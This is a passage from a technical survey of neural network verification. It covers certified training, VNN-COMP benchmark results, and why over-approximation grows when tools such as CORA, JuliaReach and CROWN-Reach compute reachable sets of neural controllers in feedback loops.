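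Engineers can also reduce the error or widen the margin before verification begins. Certified training does this by including a verifier's bound in the training objective. The simplest version uses interval arithmetic because it takes little more computation than running the network. At every training step, it computes the range of each score over the whole input box and penalises the network if any other label's highest score matches or exceeds the correct label's lowest. Training therefore tends toward weights for which even crude bounds leave a positive margin.

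In the example, f equals 2x₂ throughout most of the box, but the network computes this by subtracting one quantity from another, both of which contain x₁. At radius 0.4, interval arithmetic gives a bound of −0.6 for this network. If the network computed 2x₂ directly, the interval bound would be 0.2, which is exact. Training against the interval bound penalises the first arrangement of weights but not the second.

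This lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines an interval-based loss with a loss on adversarial examples. The table shows the four that label CIFAR-10 images. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that the label can't change. The queries are those from the first section with the 1,000-second limit, 10,000 for each network.

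| Network and permitted pixel change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Queries that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks for the larger change have input boxes four times as wide, yet they were easier to decide, probably because training for a larger change pushes the weights harder towards values that are easy to bound. But these networks mislabel more than 40% of unmodified images. For the smaller change, the wide network is slightly more accurate than the narrow one, but the tool certified fewer of its images and left more than twice as many undecided.

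### How far bounds go without splitting

SuperSimple, a baseline from RWTH Aachen University entered in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how much of this success comes from bounds alone. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and if neither gives a positive bound, it returns "unknown". It never splits a case, and it ran on a machine without a GPU.

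On the regular track it decided 1,551 of the 3,373 queries. Of these, 1,007 were counterexamples, which it found before it computed any bound. The other 544 were proofs, about 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The judges marked 14 of its answers as incorrect, all on one synthetic benchmark, SAT ReLU.

The share of 27% understates what plain bounds can do on ordinary queries. As with CIFAR-100, the proposers of the TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove, and SuperSimple proved none of the remaining ones on any of the three. Without those three benchmarks, its proofs amount to 34% of α,β-CROWN's. The two tools compare as follows on seven of the others:

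| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Network inputs | SuperSimple proofs | α,β-CROWN proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 53 | 64 |
| Relusplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 28 | 96 |
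| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 161 | 418 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 0 | 6 |

SuperSimple came closest to α,β-CROWN on the three benchmarks with the most parameters, and it proved no properties on the one with the fewest. Network size clearly does not make these queries hard. The smaller networks are tested on wider input sets. The cersyve properties cover a whole state space, and each safeNLP property covers a box that encloses the numerical representations of all the generated paraphrases of a sentence. Relusplitter is hard because of its added unstable neurons.

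SuperSimple recorded no solved queries on the large VGGNet16, MetaRoom and cGAN networks, where other tools proved many. Its lack of a GPU may have mattered as much as its lack of splitting.

### Where the method stops

Wide input sets make more neurons unstable and enlarge the gap at each unstable neuron, and these errors then widen the intervals in the next layer. In a network with few inputs, tools can respond by splitting the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons. This works well on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not on images, because halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes for five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for 3,072. For high-dimensional inputs, neuron splitting is the only practical option, and it takes a lot of computation when thousands of neurons are unstable.

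Networks trained only for accuracy pose a different problem, because many of the properties one would like to prove about them are false. VNN-COMP includes three binarised road-sign classifiers, in which most or all of the weights can only be −1 or +1. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness queries about them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so tighter bounds could not make those 36 provable. A network without special training can still be provably robust to a small enough change. For example, all 18 queries about VGGNet16, which has a standard architecture, were provable.

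Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are harder to bound than ReLUs. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by their sum. Consider a product xy, where x is at least lₓ and y is at least l_y. One valid lower bound is the linear expression l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y. Its error is exactly

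(x − lₓ)(y − l_y),

which can be as large as the width of x's interval times the width of y's. The error is small if both intervals are narrow, but it disappears only if one factor is constant. A ReLU is exact whenever it is stable, and it becomes exact after one split. A product has no such linear region, so halving the range of x halves the worst error without removing it. The exponential and the division in the softmax are curved in the same way.

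The competition results are consistent with this. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 queries about them, leaving 77 unresolved. It resolved every query about VGGNet16, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest of these transformers. Vibecheck proved 111 of the transformer queries and PyRAT 70. The organisers credited another tool, ACT, with proving all 200, but ACT gave incorrect answers on two other benchmarks, and the proposers had removed the transformer queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

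### Why NP-completeness doesn't explain the gap

The worst case remains bad for open-loop verification whatever the bounds. Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both cite the proof, from the paper that introduced Reluplex, that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The construction encodes a logical formula in neurons, as the SAT ReLU benchmark from the first section does. Let each true-or-false variable be a network input xᵢ between 0 and 1. The expression

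ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

is zero when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum of these expressions to be at most zero forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1. A clause such as "a or b or not c" is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input sets all the clause neurons to zero.

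This construction uses one neuron per clause and two per variable, the same number as the benchmark's networks. At the benchmark's upper limits of 100 variables and 500 clauses, 600 of the 700 neurons are unstable over the input box, since only the neurons ReLU(xᵢ) are stable. That allows 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Even so, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each decided all 100 queries, with time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. NP-completeness doesn't mean that a given network, or even most networks of a given size, will be slow to verify.

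Closed-loop verification is at least as hard as open-loop verification in the worst case. If the plant copies the control input into its state and the loop runs for a single step, the safety property is an ordinary open-loop query about the controller. Any method that solved all closed-loop problems quickly would therefore also solve all open-loop ones quickly. So NP-completeness alone can't explain why open-loop tools handle 138 million parameters and closed-loop tools a few thousand. Most of the features that keep the open-loop queries easy concern the size of the input set and what happens to the error, and a feedback loop changes both.

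## How do tools follow a controller and its plant through time?

A closed-loop tool can't stop once a bound turns positive, because each control step needs the whole set of states that the previous step produced. The unicycle benchmark is small enough to follow by hand. Its plant is a simple car with position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, which moves according to

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u₂, v′ = u₁ + w

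where u₁ and u₂ are the network's two outputs minus 20, and w is a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in either direction. The car starts with θ between 2.1 and 2.11 and v between 1.5 and 1.51, and each position coordinate may vary by 0.05. The network runs every 0.2 s for 10 s.

### One control step

Kochdumper and colleagues set out the procedure that CORA repeats at every control step. Most other tools follow the same outline with different shapes for the sets:

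1. Enclose the network's output. From the current set of states, the tool computes a set that contains every command the network can give.
2. Join the states and the commands. For the unicycle this gives one set in six dimensions, four for the state and two for the commands.
3. Integrate the plant. The commands stay constant until the next sample, so the tool adds the equations u₁′ = 0 and u₂′ = 0 and works out where the six-dimensional set goes in 0.2 s. It computes one set for the end of the step and another that covers every moment during it.
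4. Drop the commands. The four state variables of the end set become the starting set for the next step.

The tool checks safety properties against the sets that cover whole steps. Only the network enclosure resembles an open-loop query, and it must capture more than most such queries do, because the tool needs both the range of the commands and how they depend on the state.

### Products, cosines and time

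The plant also makes verification harder in theory. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that whether a loop can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. This is because the plant's equations of motion are nonlinear. Open-loop verification of ReLU networks, by contrast, is NP-complete and so decidable.

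The practical difficulty is already visible in the term v cos θ. A ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero, but v cos θ is curved for almost every heading and speed. Write v = 1.505 + p and θ = 2.105 + q, where p and q lie between −0.005 and 0.005 in the initial set. A first-order Taylor expansion around the centre gives

v cos θ ≈ −0.766 − 0.509p − 1.295q.

The terms the polynomial leaves out, called the remainder, come from pq and q². Over the initial set, the remainder is at most 0.00003, while the linear part varies by ±0.009. If the set is ten times as wide, the linear part varies ten times as much, but the remainder grows about a hundredfold, to 0.0033. Adding the second-order terms −0.861pq + 0.383q² to the polynomial reduces the remainder at that width to 0.00007.

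A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that contains the remainder. The true function lies inside the resulting tube around the polynomial for every input in the stated range, so a Taylor model provably encloses the function rather than only approximating it.

The tool needs a second expansion, in time. Suppose that both commands equal 1 and ignore the disturbance. The car turns and speeds up during the step, so its x coordinate doesn't change by exactly 0.2 v cos θ. The error is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 times the second derivative of x,

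x″ = u₁ cos θ − u₂ v sin θ,

which lies between −2.15 and −1.61 over the whole step. The first-order prediction is therefore off by between −0.043 and −0.032. That leaves an uncertainty of 0.011 in a coordinate that started out known to within 0.05. A second-order expansion in time reduces the added uncertainty to about 0.0009, but its new coefficient depends on four variables at once (θ, v, u₁ and u₂), and each further order adds more terms.

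This calculation used the range of θ and v during the step, which was easy to find because both change at a constant rate. In most plants the tool can't bound the remainder until it has some idea where the trajectories go, and it can't work out where they go without bounding the remainder. It escapes the circle by guessing a remainder and then checking the guess. Any solution of x′ = f(x) satisfies

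x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The tool substitutes every function inside its guessed tube into the right-hand side. If all the results stay inside the tube, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too.

Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the equation x′ = x² for starting values z between 1 and 1.25 and a time step of 1/8. They guess that the solution stays in the tube z + z²t ± 0.125. Integrating x² over this tube, starting from z, gives z + z²t plus an error between −0.047 and 0.082, which fits inside the tube, so the guess is valid. The exact solution, z/(1 − zt), differs from z + z²t by at most about 0.036. If the check fails, the tool can try a wider tube or a shorter step, so it may take many integration steps inside one control step.

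Ariadne, another tool for nonlinear systems, also begins with a rough bound on where the trajectories go. It can then refine the bound by repeating the integral or computing a Taylor series in time. According to *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), the series gives sharper error bounds after fewer iterations.

These algorithms are delicate, and Qian and Platzer found soundness bugs in two implementations of Taylor-model reachability. They propose that tools output evidence that a separate program can check. Their checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, has certified safety properties from ARCH-COMP.

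Higher orders don't always help. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that for some functions, including the sigmoid, no Taylor degree gives a useful enclosure once the input interval is too wide. The sigmoid's Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs within π of zero, and beyond that extra terms make the approximation worse. On the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole interval instead of its centre, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Sines and cosines have no such limit, so the unicycle is unaffected, but the quadrotor's and the airplane's equations contain tangents, which do have one.

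### Between the samples

A car can hit an obstacle between two control steps and be clear of it at both. A Taylor model in time handles this easily, because the tool can evaluate the same polynomial at one instant or over the whole interval. Evaluating it over the interval gives a larger set, since that set contains every position along the way. In the unicycle benchmark, the car reaches its goal region only at the last moment, and JuliaReach gets a tighter final set by evaluating its Taylor model at exactly 10 s instead of over the last time interval.

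Some tools avoid the issue by modeling the plant in discrete time steps. Akinwande and colleagues compute the next state with forward Euler, which adds the rate of change times the step length to the current state. With the two commands from the example, this would misplace the unicycle's x coordinate by 0.03 to 0.04 in a single step of 0.2 s. A proof about the discrete model does not by itself cover the car's continuous motion.

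Xie and Alanwar also verify a discrete model, though a much more accurate one, whose error per step shrinks with the fifth power of the step length. They note that extending their proofs to continuous motion would require bounding this error and enclosing the states reached during each step.

### Switching between controllers

VerticalCAS adds a difficulty unrelated to curvature, because its controller switches between networks. Each of its nine networks gives nine scores, one per advisory. The advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot and determines which network runs a second later. If a set of states straddles the border between two advisories, the tool has to follow both branches, each with its own network and accelerations.

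CROWN-Reach bounds the scores to check that the network chooses the same advisory for every state in the set. If it does, the plant is trivial to follow, because the difference in altitude changes by the same amount for every state. The initial interval from −133 to −129 feet therefore shifts without widening. Each proof took CROWN-Reach less than half a second.

The pilot's choice of acceleration adds another kind of branching. With three options for most advisories, ten decisions produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Sasaki and colleagues therefore let the tools assume one of the two fixed rules described earlier. A proof under either rule doesn't cover a pilot who chooses differently from one second to the next. CORA and JuliaReach both needed a custom program for this benchmark.

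### What each kind of set keeps

The set representation determines how much of this information is kept from one operation to the next. The wider unicycle set from the Taylor example can be written as v = 1.505 + 0.05a and θ = 2.105 + 0.05b, where the factors a and b range independently from −1 to 1. The table shows how each representation would store the rate v cos θ, with rounded coefficients.

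| Representation | Stored value of v cos θ | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.858 to −0.677 | the range of each variable separately | two numbers per variable |
| Zonotope | −0.766 − 0.025a − 0.065b ± 0.0033 | linear links between variables | one column of numbers per factor |
| Star set | as for the zonotope, with linear inequalities on a and b | linear links, and corners that the inequalities cut off | an optimisation problem to find a range |
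| Polynomial zonotope | −0.766 − 0.025a − 0.065b − 0.0022ab + 0.0010b² ± 0.00007 | curved links, and linear links between errors | a fast-growing number of terms |
| Taylor model | the same polynomial and remainder | curved links, with the errors stored as a box | a fast-growing number of terms |

The box gives the exact range of v cos θ but is the least informative entry because it doesn't record that the rate is most negative when a and b are both large. A later calculation that also uses v or θ therefore has to include combinations of values that can't occur.

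Zonotopes suit neural networks because multiplying by a weight matrix maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so only the activation functions add error. But zonotopes and star sets are always convex, so when one encloses a bent set of states, it also includes the space inside the bend. Star sets can store the triangle relaxation of a ReLU as three inequalities. They can also represent a ReLU network's output exactly by splitting at every unstable neuron, but the number of sets may double with each split.

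Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models can both represent curved sets, and they differ mainly in how they handle the remainder. A Taylor model stores a separate error interval for each variable, while a polynomial zonotope gives the errors their own factors, so it can track how an error in one neuron affects two outputs together. Kochdumper and colleagues say this prevents the rapid remainder growth they see in Taylor models.

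Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives exactly another polynomial zonotope, but each application adds terms. Four factors become 14 terms after one quadratic function and 119 after two, unless the tool merges or discards some. Xie and Alanwar show that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the curve of a sigmoid over an interval, so every sigmoid neuron adds some error.

### Early designs

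Verisig, an early tool, treated the network as part of the plant. It converted a network with sigmoid neurons into a system of differential equations with switching, then gave the whole loop to Flow*, a program that integrates differential equations with Taylor models. This avoided changing representations between the network and the plant, but every neuron became an extra state variable, and the method didn't work for ReLU networks.

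Sherlock replaced the network with a polynomial fitted to sampled outputs, plus a bound on the fitting error. Schilling and colleagues found it precise for controllers with one output but slow for those with several, because it repeats the analysis for each output. On a double pendulum controller that they had modified to suit it, Sherlock diverged after seven control steps, even when they divided each initial range into 30,000 pieces.

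NNV took the most obvious approach and connected two existing programs. It used star sets for the network and CORA for the plant, and passed sets from one to the other. Converting the sets lost so much information that those for the unicycle soon became very large, and in the 2021 competition NNV ran out of memory before finishing.

### Current designs

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. It replaces each neuron's activation function with a quadratic curve and adds a bound on the approximation error. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the curve is (s + 1)²/4 and the error band is 0.25 wide, half as wide as the band around the best straight line. The commands are polynomials in the same factors as the states, so CORA keeps track of which states lead to which commands when it joins the two sets.

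JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, so it must convert between them at every control step. To turn a Taylor model into a zonotope, it keeps the linear terms and encloses the rest in a box. A term 0.6a², for example, becomes 0.3 ± 0.3 and no longer depends on a. To limit this loss, Schilling and colleagues choose zonotopes of a special form that convert back to a Taylor model without error. They also use the converted set only as input to the network, and integrate the plant from the original Taylor model of the states. However, the new commands get their own variables, so the combined set can pair a state with a command that the network would give only for a different state. The method was the first to analyse all the benchmarks of the 2021 competition.

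CROWN-Reach uses the bound propagation described in the previous section for the network and Flow* for the plant. It computes the network bounds on a GPU and the plant's Taylor models on multiple CPU threads. Its developers say the GPU part can scale to very large networks.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) describes one way to connect linear bounds to Taylor models in a similar tool. Sending a Taylor model directly through the network gives bounds that are too loose if the model is linear, and takes too much computation if it has a higher order. The tool instead runs CROWN and forces the lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. The output then has the form a·x + b plus an interval, which is already a linear Taylor model that the plant analysis can use.

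If the plant moves in discrete steps, a tool may not need separate parts for the controller and the plant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the controller and one step of the plant as a single computation graph and bounds the next state directly. The method passes on only a range for each state variable, so the next step starts from a box. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, instead express every element of the loop in shared symbols, which preserves linear or polynomial relationships between the controller and the plant.

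No one design does best throughout the 2026 results. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to reach a proof, all measured on the same machine. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
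| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |

### Continuous feedback in immrax

In its simplest form, immrax tracks only the sides of a box. It replaces the plant with a larger system that has one equation for the lower bound of each state variable and one for the upper bound. A single simulated trajectory of the larger system encloses every trajectory of the original, which is why immrax can finish the cruise control benchmark in about a tenth of a second. A newer version tracks polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat sides, and gets a closer fit by linearising the system around a central trajectory.

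The price is a different model of the controller. Because immrax puts the network directly into the equations of motion,

x′ = f(x, N(x)),

the command changes at every instant instead of every 0.05 s or 0.1 s. This explains why immrax disagrees with the other three tools about the single pendulum. In its simulation from the highest initial angle and speed, the pendulum doesn't swing up close enough to upright within half a second. The margin must be thin, since the two versions differ only in that the sampled controller acts on a reading up to 0.05 s old. Differences can go the other way too, so immrax's four proofs don't automatically hold for a digital controller.

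### One mixed-integer program

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly encode the network and the plant in a single mixed-integer program, so the solver can handle them together. The encoding of the network is exact because each unstable ReLU gets a binary variable that selects which side of zero its input is on. All the over-approximation comes from the plant, whose curved terms the tools enclose between linear pieces. For cos θ with grid points 0.1 apart, the pieces can stay within about 0.00125 of the curve, and a finer grid reduces the error further.

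Networks with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent neurons can't be encoded exactly, because their activation functions have no linear pieces. Grids also become very large when a term depends on many variables. The quadrotor's northward velocity depends on six, so a grid with ten points along each axis would have a million points, unless the tool breaks the expression into smaller parts. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, keeps the enclosures but replaces the mixed-integer solver with bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU.

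## Why does over-approximation grow from one control step to the next?

Each control step starts from the set computed in the previous step. If that set contains states the system can't reach, the tool has to send them through the controller and the plant along with the reachable ones. Whether the resulting errors grow depends mainly on the factor by which one step multiplies the width of the computed set. If the factor is below 1, old errors fade and a long horizon only adds computing time, but if it is above 1, they compound. Growth of just 1% per step makes the set 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500.

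This factor can be above 1 even when the real system is settling down, because the tool may have discarded the information that shows it settling. According to *POLAR* (2021), which describes a tool based on Taylor models, the main challenge is accurately tracking how the reachable set depends on the initial set over many control steps. The simplest methods don't attempt this. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls computing the sets one step at a time concrete reachability. In the version that paper uses, the tool keeps only a box after each step and discards all correlations between variables and between steps.

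Over-approximation grows for three reasons, which are easier to see in a system with one or two variables than in a quadrotor. The small systems below are illustrations, not benchmarks.

### Commands paired with the wrong states

Let x be the distance of some plant from its set point, and suppose that the plant and its controller follow

xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ, uₖ = −0.6xₖ.

The distance grows by 10% per step without control and halves with it, so if x starts between −1 and 1, the true set after one controlled step is −0.5 to 0.5.

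A tool that bounds the command separately finds that 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1 and that u lies between −0.6 and 0.6, then adds the two ranges to get −1.7 to 1.7. The upper end would require x = 1 and u = 0.6 together, but the controller outputs 0.6 only when x = −1. After ten steps, the computed set is about 200 times as wide as the initial set, while the true set has shrunk to about a thousandth of the initial width.

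Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, a review of verified computation with Taylor polynomials, calls this kind of error "cancellation". Two quantities nearly cancel in reality, but interval arithmetic adds their widths. *ReachNN* (2019) criticises earlier tools on similar grounds. Those tools fed the network's output intervals directly into the plant analysis, so they could not capture the dependencies of the state variables at each control step.

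*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares two ways of combining the plant and the controller. The interconnection-based approach separates the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down, for the plant and the controller individually. The interaction-based approach adds the plant's influence to the controller's, then separates the total into upward and downward influences. For the system above, the first approach corresponds to 1.1 + 0.6 and the second to 1.1 − 0.6. The first approach is cruder but sometimes good enough. In the 2026 competition, immrax used an interconnection-mode bound to prove the cruise control property.

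The linear bounds described earlier can recover the cancellation, because they express the command as a function of the state. To see how well they do this, replace the controller with a network of two ReLUs and let the plant multiply x by a:

xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + uₖ, uₖ = −k(ReLU(xₖ) − ReLU(−xₖ)).

The bracket equals xₖ, so this controller computes exactly −kxₖ. But when x ranges from −w to w, both neurons are unstable. For an upper bound on the next state, the tool replaces ReLU(x) with its lower line αx and ReLU(−x) with its upper line (w − x)/2, which gives

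xₖ₊₁ ≤ (a − k/2 − kα)xₖ + kw/2.

The largest value of the right-hand side over the set is w multiplied by

|a − k/2 − kα| + k/2.

The lower bound is the mirror image, so each step multiplies the set's width by this expression. With a = 1.1, k = 0.6 and α = 1, the expression equals 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the true factor. With a = 2.9 and k = 2.4, the true factor is still 0.5, but the expression is at least 1.2 for every α.

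| System | True factor per step | Separate bounds | Best linear bounds | Width after 10 steps with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1, k = 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.001 times the initial width |
| a = 2.9, k = 2.4 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.2 times the initial width |

The remaining error comes from the term k/2, which reflects the gap between a ReLU and its upper linear bound. If the controller halves the true set at each step, the linear bounds are exact as long as k is at most 1. When k is between 1 and 2, the computed set still shrinks, but more slowly than the true one, and when k is above 2, it grows. So a strongly unstable plant, which needs a strong controller, is harder to verify than a mildly unstable one, even if both loops settle equally fast.

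Starting from a narrower set doesn't help here. The factor does not depend on w, because both neurons switch at x = 0 and so stay unstable however small the interval around zero is. The tool would have to split the set at zero to get an exact bound.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) followed a small example through four steps of POLAR's method and found a similar imbalance, with most of the overestimation coming from approximating the network rather than the plant. The paper proposes training the controller so that only the plant's motion needs over-approximating.

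*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) gives a more general theorem for box methods like immrax's simplest one. Assuming the controller acts continuously, the theorem limits the error based on how fast the enlarged system of bounds contracts. In the first example, the real loop contracts but the system of bounds expands, so the real loop's stability does not limit the error in the computed sets.

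### Boxes around a rotating set

Even if a tool computes each step exactly, it can lose precision when it stores the result. For example, suppose the state starts in the square with corners at (±1, ±1) and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. The corners land on the axes at a distance of √2, so the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that whole box, including the four corners that contain no reachable states, and the tool encloses the result in a larger box.

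After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, while the true set has made two and a half turns and coincides with that square. This growth, called the wrapping effect, is an old problem in the verified solution of differential equations, which Ramon Moore began to study in the 1960s. A paper by Neumaier in the proceedings volume *Validation Numerics* (1993) has the effect in its title.

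Neumaier gives a formula for its size. If a step multiplies the state by a matrix A, write |A| for the matrix in which every entry has lost its minus sign. Over many steps, the error grows by the spectral radius of |A|, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. For a rotation by an angle α of up to 90 degrees, this is

cos α + sin α.

By this formula, a tool that stores a box after every step over-approximates more when the controller runs faster and the steps are shorter. A full turn multiplies the box's width by 16 if the system makes it in 8 steps of 45 degrees, by about 200 in 36 steps of 10 degrees, and by about 480 in 360 steps of 1 degree. Each smaller rotation widens the box less, but the total growth is larger because there are more steps.

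Suppose the system also has damping that shrinks every deviation to 80% of its size at each 45-degree step. After 20 steps, the true set is about 1% of its original width, but the box is about 12 times its original width because it grows by a factor of 0.8√2 ≈ 1.13 per step. The box would shrink only if damping reduced deviations to less than about 71% of their size at each step.

The set doesn't have to rotate. In one of Neumaier's examples,

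A = (6.2 −3.8; 6.3 −3.7),

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This matrix doubles distances along one direction and halves them along another, so the true set eventually grows by a factor of 2 per step. However, the rows of |A| each add up to 10, so the box grows by a factor of 10. Starting from a square, the true set is about 7,200 times as wide after ten steps, and the box is ten billion times as wide.

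One of the ARCH-COMP plants contains a rotation. In TORA, the cart on a spring has position x₁ and velocity x₂, which follow

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃

where x₃ is the angle of the rotating weight. Apart from the small last term, the pair (x₁, x₂) turns by one radian per second, which is one radian per control step for the ReLU controller. A tool that kept only a box after each step would therefore multiply its width by 1.38 each time. The initial range of ±0.05 would exceed the permitted ±2 by the twelfth of the 20 steps. Three tools proved this property, and all of them use shapes that can turn with the set.

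These shapes reduce the wrapping effect but do not eliminate it. The polynomial in a Taylor model can rotate and bend with the set, but the remainder is still a box. Suppose a set has a half-width of 0.01 and a remainder of 0.000001, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. Unless the tool limits wrapping in some other way, the remainder is as wide as the set after 27 steps. Neumaier therefore rejected as unfounded a claim that Taylor models practically eliminate the effect.

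Neumaier accepted that they can work very well with extra techniques. One of these, shrink wrapping, enlarges the set of initial states just enough to absorb the remainder, then resets the remainder to zero. Software using it enclosed an asteroid's path for ten years, which earlier methods could not do. Neumaier expected shrink wrapping to work poorly where the system expands in some directions and contracts in others.

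Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping slows their tool, CLIPPER, which reports each set as a box. Because the vehicle's changing heading rotates the set, they think CLIPPER has to refine more to compensate. On discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, CLIPPER took 79 seconds for the unicycle and CORA took 13. On the two navigation controllers, CLIPPER took 865 and 106 seconds and CORA took 265 and 7. On the cruise control benchmark, which has no heading, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60.

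### Errors that grow faster than the set

The growth factors so far have been constants, so a set twice as wide produces an error twice as large. Many errors grow faster than that. The remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion is proportional to the square of the set's width, which is why the remainder for the unicycle's v cos θ grew about a hundredfold when the set became ten times as wide.

Something similar can happen inside the controller. Suppose the points where its ReLUs switch are spread evenly over the state space. A set twice as wide then contains about twice as many switching points, so about twice as many neurons are unstable. The gap at each of them also about doubles, so the total error roughly quadruples. Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent neurons curve instead of switching, and the error of a straight-line bound on a curve also grows with the square of the interval's width,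 as long as the interval is not too wide.

A simple model combines the two kinds of error:

wₖ₊₁ = ρwₖ + cwₖ².

Here w is the width of the computed set, ρ is the constant factor from the previous examples and c measures the curvature. The set keeps its width exactly when w = ρw + cw², which gives a threshold of

w = (1 − ρ)/c.

Below the threshold the set shrinks, and above it the set grows at an increasing rate. With ρ = 0.8 and c = 2 the threshold is 0.1. Two starting widths on either side of it develop as follows:

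| Control step | Starting width 0.09 | Starting width 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.204 |
| 15 | 0.033 | 1.86 |
| 17 | 0.024 | 148 |

The wider set shows no obvious problem for ten steps and then grows very rapidly. The squared term represents the tool's error, not the plant's motion, so the real system could be equally stable in both cases.

Lost correlation and wrapping both raise ρ, which lowers the threshold. With c = 2, a loop that contracts by half at every step has a threshold of 0.25 if the tool captures the contraction fully. If the tool's losses raise ρ to 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.025, and once ρ reaches 1, no initial set is narrow enough to keep shrinking. The tool may still verify a narrow set, because the proof covers a fixed number of steps and the set may not grow too large in that time.

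Neumaier cites a theorem of this kind for differential equations. In exact arithmetic and under natural conditions, a method can enclose all the trajectories over any chosen time span if the initial set is narrow enough for that span. The theorem does not guarantee that an engineer's initial set is narrow enough. Neumaier also warns that a Taylor model usually overestimates heavily over a sufficiently wide box and may do worse than plain interval arithmetic.

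### What a single query avoids

An open-loop verifier makes the same approximations but doesn't reuse the result. In the two-neuron example with a radius of 0.4, the bound's error of 0.15 did no harm. If that output had been the state of a plant, the next step would have started from a set that was 0.15 too wide, and the tool would have added a new error to it.

Errors also build up from layer to layer within a deep network, as the section on bound propagation showed, because each layer takes its input from the previous one. Neumaier's definition of wrapping is broad enough to cover this, since it includes any deep sequence of nested operations. But VGGNet16 has only 16 layers of weights, while the quadrotor's four-layer controller runs 50 times, which makes 200 layers, with the plant's motion after every fourth layer.

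An open-loop tool carries its final bound back to the network's input as one linear expression, without reducing it to a box along the way. Most closed-loop tools lose at least part of this linear relation to the input when they pass from the network to the plant or from one step to the next. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, say that bounding several steps at once gives tighter bounds because it avoids the over-approximation error of each separate step.

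Engineers can train an image classifier until crude bounds are enough for the whole computation. In a feedback loop, they can train the controller this way but not the plant, whose equations are given.

### The docking spacecraft

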